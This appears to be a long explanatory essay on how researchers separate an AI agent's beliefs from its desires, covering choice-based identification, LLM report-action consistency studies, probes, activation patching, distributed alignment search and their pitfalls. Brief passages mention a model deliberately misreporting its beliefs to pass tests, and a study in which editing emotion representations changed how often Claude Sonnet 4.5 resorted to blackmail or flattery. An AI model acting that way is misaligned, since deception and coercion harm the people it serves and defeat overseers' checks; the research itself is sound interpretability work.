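Experimenters can also change the task. Suppose they ask both agents from the first example to avoid the key instead. The first agent goes right because it still thinks the key is probably on the left. If the second agent only liked finding keys in the left room, it now has no reason to prefer either room, so experimenters can tell the two agents apart. The second agent will keep matching the first only if success at any task matters four times as much to it when the key is on the left. A weight that applied to every task would function much like a belief.

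Changing the odds can separate even these agents. Suppose the experimenter announces that, with probability λ, they will put the key in the right room before the agent enters, and otherwise leave it where it is. If both agents are trying to reach the key, going left scores 0.8 × (1 − λ) for each. Going right scores 0.2 + 0.8λ for the first agent, so it switches to the right room when λ passes 0.375. For the second, going right scores 0.2 + 0.2λ, so it switches only when λ passes 0.6. If λ is 0.5, the first agent goes right and the second goes left. The second agent's payoffs of 1.6 and 0.4 offset its different beliefs at the original odds but not at the new ones.

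The experimenter could also place the key by a lottery with known odds, so that the agents' earlier beliefs about its location no longer matter. The first agent would choose left whenever the chance of left was above 50 per cent, and the second whenever it was above 20 per cent. The experimenter could work out each agent's relative payoffs from these thresholds, and then its beliefs from the earlier switching points.

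This method assumes that the agents believe the announcement and that their payoffs stay the same when the odds change. Baccelli proves a related result for agents that can influence which state occurs. If an agent's options produce enough different probability distributions over the states, only one set of beliefs fits its choices, provided that any effect of the state on utility is the same for every option. Without that condition, the problem of separating beliefs from utilities returns for each option. Baccelli extends the result to some agents that have no influence over the state but judge each option by the most pessimistic odds they consider possible. For these agents, it is unclear whether the recovered odds measure belief alone or belief mixed with caution.

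### What robust agents must know

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses a similar idea to prove a much more general result. A causal model specifies which variables affect which others, and how likely each value of a variable is given its causes, so it can be used to predict what will happen if someone changes one of them. The paper shows that if an agent makes the best decision under a large enough set of changes, an observer can use its decisions alone to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its payoff. The proof mixes changes in different proportions and looks for the points where the best decision switches, as it did at λ = 0.375. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

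The theorem has several conditions:

1. The observer knows the agent's utility function.
2. The agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that its payoff depends on. Classifying images meets this condition, while steering a robot usually doesn't. Richens and Everitt expect that future work can relax it.
3. The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
4. The agent knows which change has occurred, and does well under every "local" change to every variable and every random mixture of such changes. A local change sets or remaps a variable's values without regard to the other variables.

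Even then, the theorem holds for "almost all" environments, since in some finely tuned ones a variable can change without affecting the best decision.

The fourth condition is extremely demanding, and current networks seem unlikely to meet it outside a very small environment. Richens and Everitt expect that agents that cope with fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model. The first condition matters more for separating beliefs from desires. The theorem recovers what an agent must know once the observer has been told what the agent wants, so it doesn't solve the rescaling problem.

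It also leaves open how the agent stores its knowledge. Richens and Everitt describe the policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that someone could work out one from the other. An agent in the key example could store only the rule "go left if λ is below 0.375". An observer who knew the payoffs could calculate from this that the chance of left was 0.8, but the agent would have no state that represented 0.8. The 0.375 it stores depends on the payoffs as well as the odds. A longer set of rules could handle other changes in the same way.

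The two agents would behave differently if the prize in the right room doubled. An agent that stored 0.8 separately could work out that it should now switch when λ reaches about 0.17, whereas the agent with the stored rule would still switch at 0.375. Richens and Everitt keep the utility function fixed, so their theorem doesn't require an agent to handle such reward revaluation.

### Comparing a model's reports with its decisions

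One can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by offering them a choice between a dollar if the first happens and a dollar if the second happens. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this doesn't work well for language models, which can't receive the dollar and might not care about it if they could.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) doesn't assume that a model has particular utilities. It tests whether the probability a model reports could be the belief behind its decisions under at least one set of utilities that depend only on the action and the true state. It excludes utilities that also depend on the evidence, because they could explain any diagnosis if the model simply assigned high utility to that diagnosis whenever it saw the patient's symptoms.

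Researchers gave four language models descriptions of patients in four medical settings: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. Each setting had 200 cases, and each case was repeated five times. The models reported the probability that the patient had the condition and, in a separate conversation, chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The researchers then ran two tests.

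The first test was whether a model's action was independent of the patient's true condition, given the reported probability. Suppose a model reports 30 per cent for two groups of patients but diagnoses the condition more often in the group that really has it. The model must then be using information missing from its report. All 16 combinations of model and setting failed this test. Adding the action to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 15 per cent on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5 to 6 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5. Rounding or random variation in the reports could also cause these failures, so they don't necessarily mean that the models had hidden beliefs.

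The second test was whether models became more likely to choose actions suited to the condition as the reported probability rose. They clearly did in nine combinations of model and condition, six others were consistent with a weaker version of the pattern, and Llama failed the test for fever.

Yamin and colleagues note that a model could pass both tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. The tests also can't show whether the reported probabilities are on the right scale. If every probability were squared, turning 0.8 into 0.64, the reports would keep the same information and order, and both tests would give the same results.

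Knowing the stakes helps to check the scale of a model's reported probabilities. Smolin and Wilder gave models the same decision in three forms. The prompt either told the model to act if the probability was above one third, said that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that would win two points or lose one. An agent that maximised expected points would act above a probability of one third in all three. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was a bet, but the strongest models stayed close to the intended threshold in every form. This is fairly good evidence that the strongest models' reported probabilities are on the right scale, provided that the models adopt the stakes in the prompt.

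Even a clear mismatch between a report and an action can be hard to interpret. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a model that moved around a grid containing a key, a door and a goal. The researchers selected three decisions in which the model tried to move into a blocked square. In all three, it correctly reported that the way was blocked when asked about the same scene. Three selected cases can't show how often this happens, but they show that a bad move needn't come from a false belief or an odd desire, because the model may have had the information and failed to use it.

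### "Superficial beliefs"

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compare models' choices with the reasons the models give. They had models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The drugs, for example, had ratings for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. For each model, the researchers fitted the equation

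log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f,

where p is the probability of choosing option A, d_f is A's advantage over B on attribute f, and β_f is the weight of that attribute. The attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice counted as its "driver".

On new problems, the equation predicted 80.4 per cent of the models' choices. Giving every attribute the same weight was about 11 per cent less accurate. But the attribute a model said mattered most was the driver only 61.0 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreements were close calls, but in the others the driver seems to have been the better guide. In 314 cases where the two differed, deleting the driver from the prompt changed the choice 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 36.0 per cent for the attribute the model had named.

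Freedman and Toni call the pattern a weak form of "superficial belief", limited to simple, artificial decisions. There is good evidence that the models' choices have a stable structure, but it is less clear that the structure consists of beliefs. The prompt asked which drug would most improve patients' outcomes over five years. A large weight on safety could mean that a model expected safer drugs to produce better outcomes, which would be a belief, or that it favoured safe drugs regardless of the outcomes, which would be closer to a desire. An experimenter could try to separate these by telling the model that safety does not affect outcomes for a particular group of patients and checking whether the weight disappears.

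## How do probing and intervention work, and how can each mislead?

Two agents can make the same choices while having different beliefs and desires, so it helps to look inside them. Researchers do this for neural networks with probes and interventions. Both methods usually fit a direction or subspace to data, and the fit can succeed for reasons that have little to do with how the network works.

### Reading a property off activations

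Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer of a network contains the location of the key. They run the network on many pictures of the two rooms, save the list of activations h for each picture, and give it the label y = 1 if the key is on the left and y = 0 if it is on the right. The most common kind of probe, logistic regression, estimates the probability of "left" as

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

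Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the total, and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses w and b to minimise the average of

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p),

which is small when the probe gives the correct label a high probability. The researcher then tests the probe on new pictures. As Herrmann and Levinstein stress, a probe has no access to the original input, so it has to work from the activations alone.

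A simpler method averages the activations over all the pictures with the key on the left, does the same for the right, and subtracts:

δ = μ_left − μ_right.

This is the difference of means, and δ · h can serve as the probe's score. The two methods can disagree. Suppose a network has the activations h₁ = k + n and h₂ = n, where k is again the key's location (+1 or −1) and n is the brightness of the picture, which is unrelated to the key. Brightness averages out, so the difference of means is (2, 0), and the score mixes location with brightness. Logistic regression can do better by using h₁ − h₂, which is exactly k. But the activations actually change by (2, 0) when the key moves from right to left. Pushing them along (1, −1) would also change the network's record of the brightness, so the best direction for reading a property isn't always the best one for editing it.

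Both methods need labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method that doesn't, called contrast-consistent search. The researcher turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". They subtract each group's average activations, so that the probe can't simply detect which answer the text contains, and train a probe p to minimise the average of

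[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is true. The second term penalises hedging. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0 + 0.25, while one that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0 + 0.01.

This formula has no term for truth, though. A probe that picked "yes" for every question about dogs and "no" for every other question would have a loss of zero. The formula also does not determine which end of the scale means "true", so researchers have to settle that separately.

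### Changing activations

Ablation removes part of a network's computation. A researcher can set some activations to zero or to their average value, or remove a single direction v, of length 1, from the activation vector h by replacing h with h − (v · h)v. Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

Activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention, replaces some of a model's activations on one input with those from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give an example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations of one component, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with that component's activations replaced by the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component is probably important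 for recalling where landmarks are.

A belief-like state might occupy a subspace rather than a component. To find such subspaces, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, developed distributed alignment search. In the form given by *ReFT* (2024), which adapts the technique to fine-tuning, the swap is

h_new = h + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h).

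The list h contains the d activations on the current input, and h_source contains the same d activations on another input. R is a table with r rows and d columns. Its rows are directions of length 1, at right angles to each other, that together define the subspace. Multiplying R by h gives h's r coordinates in that subspace, so the bracket is the difference between the two inputs' coordinates. Rᵀ, which is R with its rows turned into columns, converts this difference into changes to the d activations. The part of h outside the subspace stays the same.

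For example, in the network with two mixed units, a₁ = k + g and a₂ = k − g, suppose the key is on the right and the agent wants to reach it, so k = −1, g = 1 and the activations are (0, −2). The source input has the key on the left and an agent that wants to avoid it, so k = 1, g = −1 and the activations are (0, 2). Swapping a₁ alone changes nothing, because it is 0 in both cases, and swapping a₂ alone changes both the location and the goal. But if R has the single row (1/√2, 1/√2), then R h = −√2 and R h_source = √2. The formula adds (2, 2) to the original activations and gives (2, 0), which is what the network would compute for k = 1 and g = 1, so only the location has changed.

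Nobody knows R in advance. Researchers use a hypothesis about the network's algorithm, such as m = k × g, to predict the output after each swap. They then adjust R, keeping the network's weights fixed, to make those predicted outputs as probable as possible. They also have to choose the number of rows in R, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns this too. The percentage of swaps that produce the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy.

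Geiger and colleagues tested distributed alignment search on a small network that received two pairs of objects and had to answer "true" if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. They hypothesised that the network first computed whether each pair matched. In the network's first layer, the method reached 100 per cent accuracy on this hypothesis, compared with 60 per cent for a search over groups of individual units. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. A researcher looking at individual units would have missed most of this structure.

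### A used number and an idle copy

Suppose an agent always wants to reach the key, and its network has two activations that both equal the key's location, so h₁ = k and h₂ = k. The output is

m = 1 × h₁ + 0 × h₂.

Probes on h₁ and h₂ each get the key's location right every time. When the key is on the right, the activations are (−1, −1) and the output is −1. Replacing h₁ with its value from a picture with the key on the left gives (1, −1), and the output changes to 1. Replacing only h₂ in the same way gives (−1, 1), and the output stays at −1. The intervention shows that the network uses only h₁, which neither probe could reveal.

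This works because the experimenter swapped the numbers one at a time. A logistic regression trained on both would usually give them equal weight. Swapping along the resulting probe's direction would change both numbers to 1 and reverse the move, even though the network uses only one of them. A successful intervention on a probe's direction therefore doesn't mean that the network uses everything the probe reads.

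### The network that learned Othello

The best-known case of decoding a network's representation of the world and then editing it involves the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games. They trained it only to predict the next move and did not give it the board or the rules. After training, it predicted an illegal move only about 0.01 per cent of the time.

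The researchers trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums, were wrong about 20 per cent of the time. Probes with an extra layer were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time at the network's best layer, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and checked whether the network's predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors, measured against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. For boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These results are strong evidence that the network used its record of the board to choose moves.

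Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that earlier linear probes had failed because of how researchers had posed the question. When linear probes instead classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, they were over 99 per cent accurate in the later layers. Nanda and colleagues could also change the network's record of a disc by adding a vector to the activations.

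The reason is algebraic. Let s be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then s × t, with +1 for black. A weighted sum of s and t can't produce this product, but a probe with an extra layer can. The original probes therefore succeeded partly because they did this calculation themselves.

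The Othello network also had only one task, predicting legal moves. The edits show that the network used its board state for that task, but they couldn't show whether it would use the same state for a different goal, such as losing on purpose.

### When the probe does the work

A sufficiently flexible probe can learn a task instead of finding the answer in the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. ELMo had no reason to represent these labels, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which label went with which word. They defined

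selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On one layer of ELMo, a linear probe identified 97.2 per cent of parts of speech and 71.2 per cent of random labels. The difference between the two, called selectivity, was 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer identified 97.3 per cent of parts of speech but also 92.8 per cent of random labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The second probe's high accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because it did nearly as well on labels that meant nothing.

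A useful second check is to run the probe on a network with random weights, as Li and colleagues did. This shows how much a probe can extract from the input after random weights have scrambled it. Neither check can show that the network uses what the probe finds, since the idle copy in the two-number example would pass both.

### Properties that travel together

If every picture with the key on the left also has a lamp on the left, a probe for the key might be detecting the lamp instead. Similarly, a probe for truth might detect whether a statement is something people commonly say. The standard control is to test the probe on data where one property is present without the other, such as pictures with the key on the left and the lamp on the right.

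Interventions can also lead researchers to mistake one property for others that accompany it. Geiger and colleagues applied distributed alignment search to BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a car" follows from the same sentence with "taxi" in place of "car". They hypothesized that BERT computed whether one word implied the other, and swaps in a subspace of one layer supported this with 100 per cent accuracy. But when they searched within that subspace, they could split it with about 98 per cent accuracy into one part for the identity of the first word and another for the identity of the second, which showed that it represented the words themselves rather than the relation between them.

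The same search had the opposite result on the network that compared pairs of objects. Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, so that network did seem to represent "these two match" without separately recording the objects in the same subspace. An experimenter could similarly check whether the subspace for a supposed belief about the key splits into raw details of the picture from which later layers work out the location.

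### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues describe a stranger problem, in which a swap creates the very mechanism that it seems to reveal. Their toy network takes a number x and computes three activations, (x, 0, x). Its output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃,

which always equals x. The first activation contains x but isn't connected to the output. The second is connected but is always zero. Only the third carries x to the output.

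Suppose the network is processing x = 1, so its activations are (1, 0, 1). An experimenter takes the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally and replaces the activations' component along it with the value from x = 5. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. One would expect this result if the network stored x along this direction, but the information about x came from h₁, which does not affect the output, and the intervention changed the output through h₂, which is normally inactive.

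Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. When a sentence says that Mary and John went to a store and then stops at "John gave some milk to", the model completes it with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. They looked for a direction that recorded which name came first, and measured how much a swap along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name. On their scale, 0 per cent means no change and 100 per cent means the preference disappears on average.

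| What they swapped | In a multi-layer perceptron | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by distributed alignment search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

For the multi-layer perceptron, most of the effect vanished when they removed the part of the direction that the next set of weights ignores. Swapping all the activations slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the residual stream, the three results were similar, which is what one would expect of a direction that the model really uses. (There, the "disconnected part" was the part that three attention components important for this task couldn't read.)

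In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object to calling these results illusions. They apply the same test to h₃, the activation that clearly determines the toy network's output. Part of the direction (0, 0, 1) lies in a combination of h₂ and h₃ that cancels out in the output. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap from x = 5 into x = 1 then gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore rejects the one direction everyone agrees is genuine.

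Wu and colleagues also point out that the swap in the multi-layer perceptron changed GPT-2's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components may each contribute part of a signal, so a component that consistently halves the model's preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. They had also reported similar effects for factual recall, but Wu and colleagues reply that those directions were trained on a single pair of facts and would probably not work for any others.

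The reply shows that removing the disconnected part isn't a reliable test by itself, but it explains less well why swapping the whole layer failed. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, and that direction seems unlikely to reveal what GPT-2 had learned. An experimenter who finds a promising direction should therefore also swap the whole component and check which earlier parts of the network write to the direction and which later parts read from it.

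### Maps that can fit anything

Distributed alignment search uses a linear map, R, but a network might store information nonlinearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a map that can be any reversible function can make any network appear to implement any algorithm that solves the same task. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input, that every layer can in principle produce every output, and that the network gets the right answers.

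Intuitively, if each input produces different activations, a flexible enough map can identify the input from them, compute what the hypothesised algorithm would do, and set the activations to give the required output. The lookup network could then appear to compute k and g and multiply them, even though it has no variable for the key's location.

This also happened in practice when Sutter and colleagues used non-linear maps to test language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent even on models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. Linear maps gave more sensible results, with accuracy that rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But their accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's own, so the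 linear maps may also have learned part of the task.

Restricting the search to linear maps only partly solves the problem. Geiger and colleagues tried their method on small random networks and couldn't raise the accuracy above chance. When they made the hidden layer far larger than the input, accuracy rose, because the search had more random structure to exploit. A real belief-like state also might not be linear. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose how complex the map should be, and compare the problem to the unresolved debate about complex probes.

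Researchers can check a map by testing it on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained their map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low, which suggests it had memorised details of the training examples. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes the usual strategy as hypothesising an algorithm and then searching for a mapping to the network. Researchers can also test rival algorithms with the same kind of map, because a good score for one algorithm means little if its rivals score just as well.

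Some later work includes such checks from the start. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studies how models represent characters' beliefs. It uses only linear maps, compares each result with random subspaces, and checks that removing some of the subspaces it studies affects the model's answers in ordinary runs.

### Activations the network never produces

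An edit can also produce activations that no real input would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose all the natural activations for some category, including (1, 0) and (0, 1), lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and so outside the circle. The paper also reports that three common methods, including distributed alignment search, produced unnatural activations in real models.

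Another of their examples shows why this matters. A small network has to tell category A from category B. The activations for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and for B they are (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit in the next layer computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄),

which is zero in all four cases. The difference of means between A and B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B case gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the silent unit switches on with a value of 0.5. The network now answers "A", as the experimenter hoped, but only because of a unit that plays no part in recognising any real A.

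Such an edit can also have delayed effects. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third possible answer, C, and a number that represents the context. Normally, the network answers "C" only when this number is above 1. After the edit, it answers "C" when the number is above 0.75. An experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would see nothing wrong.

Some unnatural activations are harmless, for instance if they differ from natural ones only in ways that later layers ignore. Whether they matter also depends on the claim being tested. If a network's training examples always paired "key on the left" with the goal of reaching the key, then testing whether the location and the goal are separable would require a combination that never occurred in training, so researchers couldn't run the test if they avoided all unusual activations.

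To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to distributed alignment search. For each swap, they average natural activations that already have the intended values, call the result h_CL, and penalise the edited activations ĥ by

½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL).

The first term measures the distance between the two lists, and the second favours lists that point in the same direction. In an artificial task, replacing the usual objective with a version of this penalty cut a measure of the mismatch with natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty also reduced the mismatch without lowering accuracy. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller mismatch makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out, so experimenters should still check for units that switch on only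 after an edit and repeat the edit in varied contexts.

### Backup mechanisms

The problems with interventions described so far make a network seem to use something that it doesn't. Makelov and colleagues note that backup mechanisms can do the opposite, making an important component look as if it doesn't matter. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) identified the attention components that GPT-2 uses to copy the correct name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. When they disabled the main ones, the model's preference for the correct name fell by only about 5 per cent, because other components that normally do little took over.

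Suppose h₁ and h₂ both contain the key's location, and a network's output equals h₁ unless h₁ is zero, in which case it equals h₂. Setting h₁ to zero has no effect, although h₁ normally determines every move. Swapping h₁ from −1 to 1 reverses the move, because the backup, h₂, is used only when h₁ is zero. In a real network, a swap can still trigger a backup, so researchers can also disable suspected backups or hold later components at their normal values while removing the first one. Without such checks, an ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the state.

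## What would a network have to do to pass a test for a separate belief state?

Probes and interventions can show that a network contains a state and that the state affects its output. Goals and plans affect output too, so a test for a separate belief state also has to specify what beliefs do that other states don't.

### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling a state in a language model belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

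A state is accurate if decoding it gives mostly true answers to questions that the model should be able to answer. The test requires accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on much of the internet. It is easier to check answers against uncontroversial facts. Someone interpreting a stranger's language would likewise start with sentences about the rain rather than monetary policy.

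However, nearly every settled truth is also widely accepted and easy to look up, so a probe that is accurate on uncontroversial facts could be detecting any of these three properties. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that the accuracy of probes fell from over 80 per cent on common facts to between 40 and 60 per cent when the data included sentences containing "not".

Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to be roughly consistent. If they are probabilities, the values for a statement and its negation should add up to 1. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and the decoding should also work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Without some coherence, it would be unclear what the model believed. Researchers can test for coherence even when nobody knows the truth. For example,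 nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but the probabilities of the two should still add up to 1. Coherence alone is too weak a test, though, because many things other than belief are coherent. For example, a state that marked what was true in Sherlock Holmes's London could be perfectly consistent.

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work for every subject, including cities, numbers and job applicants. If "true" pointed in one direction for cities and in the opposite direction for plants, the state would fail this requirement, even though a researcher could decode each one separately. Uniformity lets researchers decode beliefs about subjects for which they have no labelled examples. But uniformity isn't enough by itself, since a direction that recorded whether a sentence was in the past tense could also work for every subject.

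Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, meaning it makes a representation useful to the people studying it. They accept that a model might track truth in a more piecemeal way, and that better tools could reveal order in what now looks scattered. A lack of uniformity is therefore fairly weak evidence against a distinct role for belief. It matters more whether the scattered representations respond to evidence and guide action in the same way.

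The use requirement is that the model rely on the state as one relies on a belief. Suppose someone who wants to save money asks whether to buy a $50 record player or a similar one for $75. If an experimenter pushes the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards "false", the model should recommend the $75 one as the cheaper option. This prediction depends on the model's goal, because a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive would both benefit from true beliefs but would use them differently.

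Use alone is also insufficient, because states other than beliefs influence behaviour. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, applies the four criteria to representations of emotion. In experiments on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, altering these representations changed how often the model resorted to blackmail or flattery. Zare regards this as use only in a "role-neutral" sense, because it shows that the states have effects, but not that these are the effects of emotions. Accuracy has no direct equivalent for emotions, because fear isn't true or false.

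Even together, the four criteria don't require beliefs to be separate from desires. If a network acts to make a single picture of the future come true and usually succeeds, the picture will be accurate. It could also be coherent, work the same way for every subject and guide everything the network does. Herrmann and Levinstein could reply that this isn't a role "appropriate for belief", but checking whether performance drops when the picture becomes less accurate wouldn't distinguish this role from a belief's.

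### Information, use and misrepresentation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three criteria for when a network's activations represent a property, such as whether a noun is singular. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding gives a test for each criterion.

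To test whether a network has information about a property, an experimenter checks whether a probe can predict the property on new inputs. To test whether the network uses that information, the experimenter removes it and checks that the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If it loses the information that the subject is singular, the two should become about equally likely. If it instead switches to "was" 99 per cent of the time, the output might be worse, but this wouldn't show that the model had been using the subject's number.

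To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter corrects a suspected error and checks whether the output improves. If a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" because it has wrongly recorded "waltzes" as a verb, changing that record to "noun" should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a successful correction in which changing a model's record of whether a subject was singular or plural made it better at choosing the verb form.

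Herrmann and Levinstein consider a misrepresentation requirement redundant for belief, since anything that marks statements as true can also mark false ones as true. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria. It is still useful for designing experiments. A false belief should produce a predictable mistake, such as walking straight to the empty room, whereas removing a belief might only make the agent hesitate or choose at random. Replacing the content of a state is therefore a more informative test than deleting it.

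Harding also requires each intervention to leave other properties alone. If h is the list of activations, a(h) is the list after the edit and p_Y is a probe for some other property Y, then

D(p_Y(h) ‖ p_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0.

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. Harding wants this to hold for every plausible probe of every other property. In practice, experimenters can check only some properties, and they can compare the side effects with those of random edits of the same size.

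If the edit targets the key's location and Y is the agent's goal, this condition comes close to a definition of separability. It has to hold in both directions, so an edit to the goal must also leave the location unchanged. If researchers search thoroughly and find no such edits, that is some evidence that the network doesn't represent the two separately.

### What separation requires

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines belief by the actions it leads to. On his definition, someone who believes that the key is on the left tends to do what would fulfil their desires, "whatever they are", if the key were there and their other beliefs were true. Because this must hold for any desire, a state that makes an agent go left only when it wants the key is closer to a rule for getting keys than to a belief about where the key is.

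A separate belief state should combine with any goal the network has, including goals that the experimenter did not use to find the state. It should also serve more than one task. For example, a state that guides an agent to a key should also help it answer questions, draw a map or lock the correct door.

Finally, the state should respond to evidence and not to incentives. Suppose a clue makes it 80 per cent likely that the key is on the left, and the agent wants to reach it. If the experimenter makes the prize on the right five times as valuable, the agent should go right, but its internal estimate should still be 80 per cent for the left. If the decoded number changes with the prize, it probably measures how attractive each room is. People's desires sometimes influence their beliefs, so a slight influence of incentives need not disqualify a state.

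### A two-factor swap

The following test is an illustration, not a published experiment. A network reads a description of the rooms and an instruction to reach or avoid the key. The experimenter then asks it either to choose a room or to answer the question "where is the key?" The experimenter varies the wording and uses every combination of key location and goal equally often, so that neither predicts the other.

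The experimenter next uses distributed alignment search to fit a belief subspace and a goal subspace. They could fit the belief subspace using only answers to the question, and the goal subspace using only moves, so that the fit doesn't assume the conclusion. They then test each subspace on both answers and moves. Each test copies a subspace's activations from one input, the donor, into a run on another, the recipient. The copying must happen before the network receives the request, so that both tasks rely on the same edited state.

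Suppose the key is on the left in the recipient and the goal is to reach it. Without a swap, the network should move left and answer "left". The table gives predictions for two donors, both with the key on the right.

| What comes from the donor | Donor's goal is to avoid the key | Donor's goal is to reach the key |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Move left, answer "left" | Move left, answer "left" |
| Belief about the key | Move right, answer "right" | Move right, answer "right" |
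| Goal | Move right, answer "left" | Move left, answer "left" |
| Belief and goal | Move left, answer "right" | Move right, answer "right" |
| Action plan | Move left, answer "left" | Move right, answer "left" |
| A record used only for answers | Move left, answer "right" | Move left, answer "right" |

When the donor has the opposite goal, swapping either the belief or the goal makes the network move right, because the move is the product of the belief and the goal (m = k × g). Only the network's answer to the question shows which one was swapped.

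Swapping in an action plan instead transfers the donor's move. A donor that avoids a key on the right goes left, like the recipient, so swapping in its plan changes nothing. A donor whose goal is to reach the key goes right, so its plan would make the recipient go right while still answering "left". Using both donors gives each row of the table a different pattern of results.

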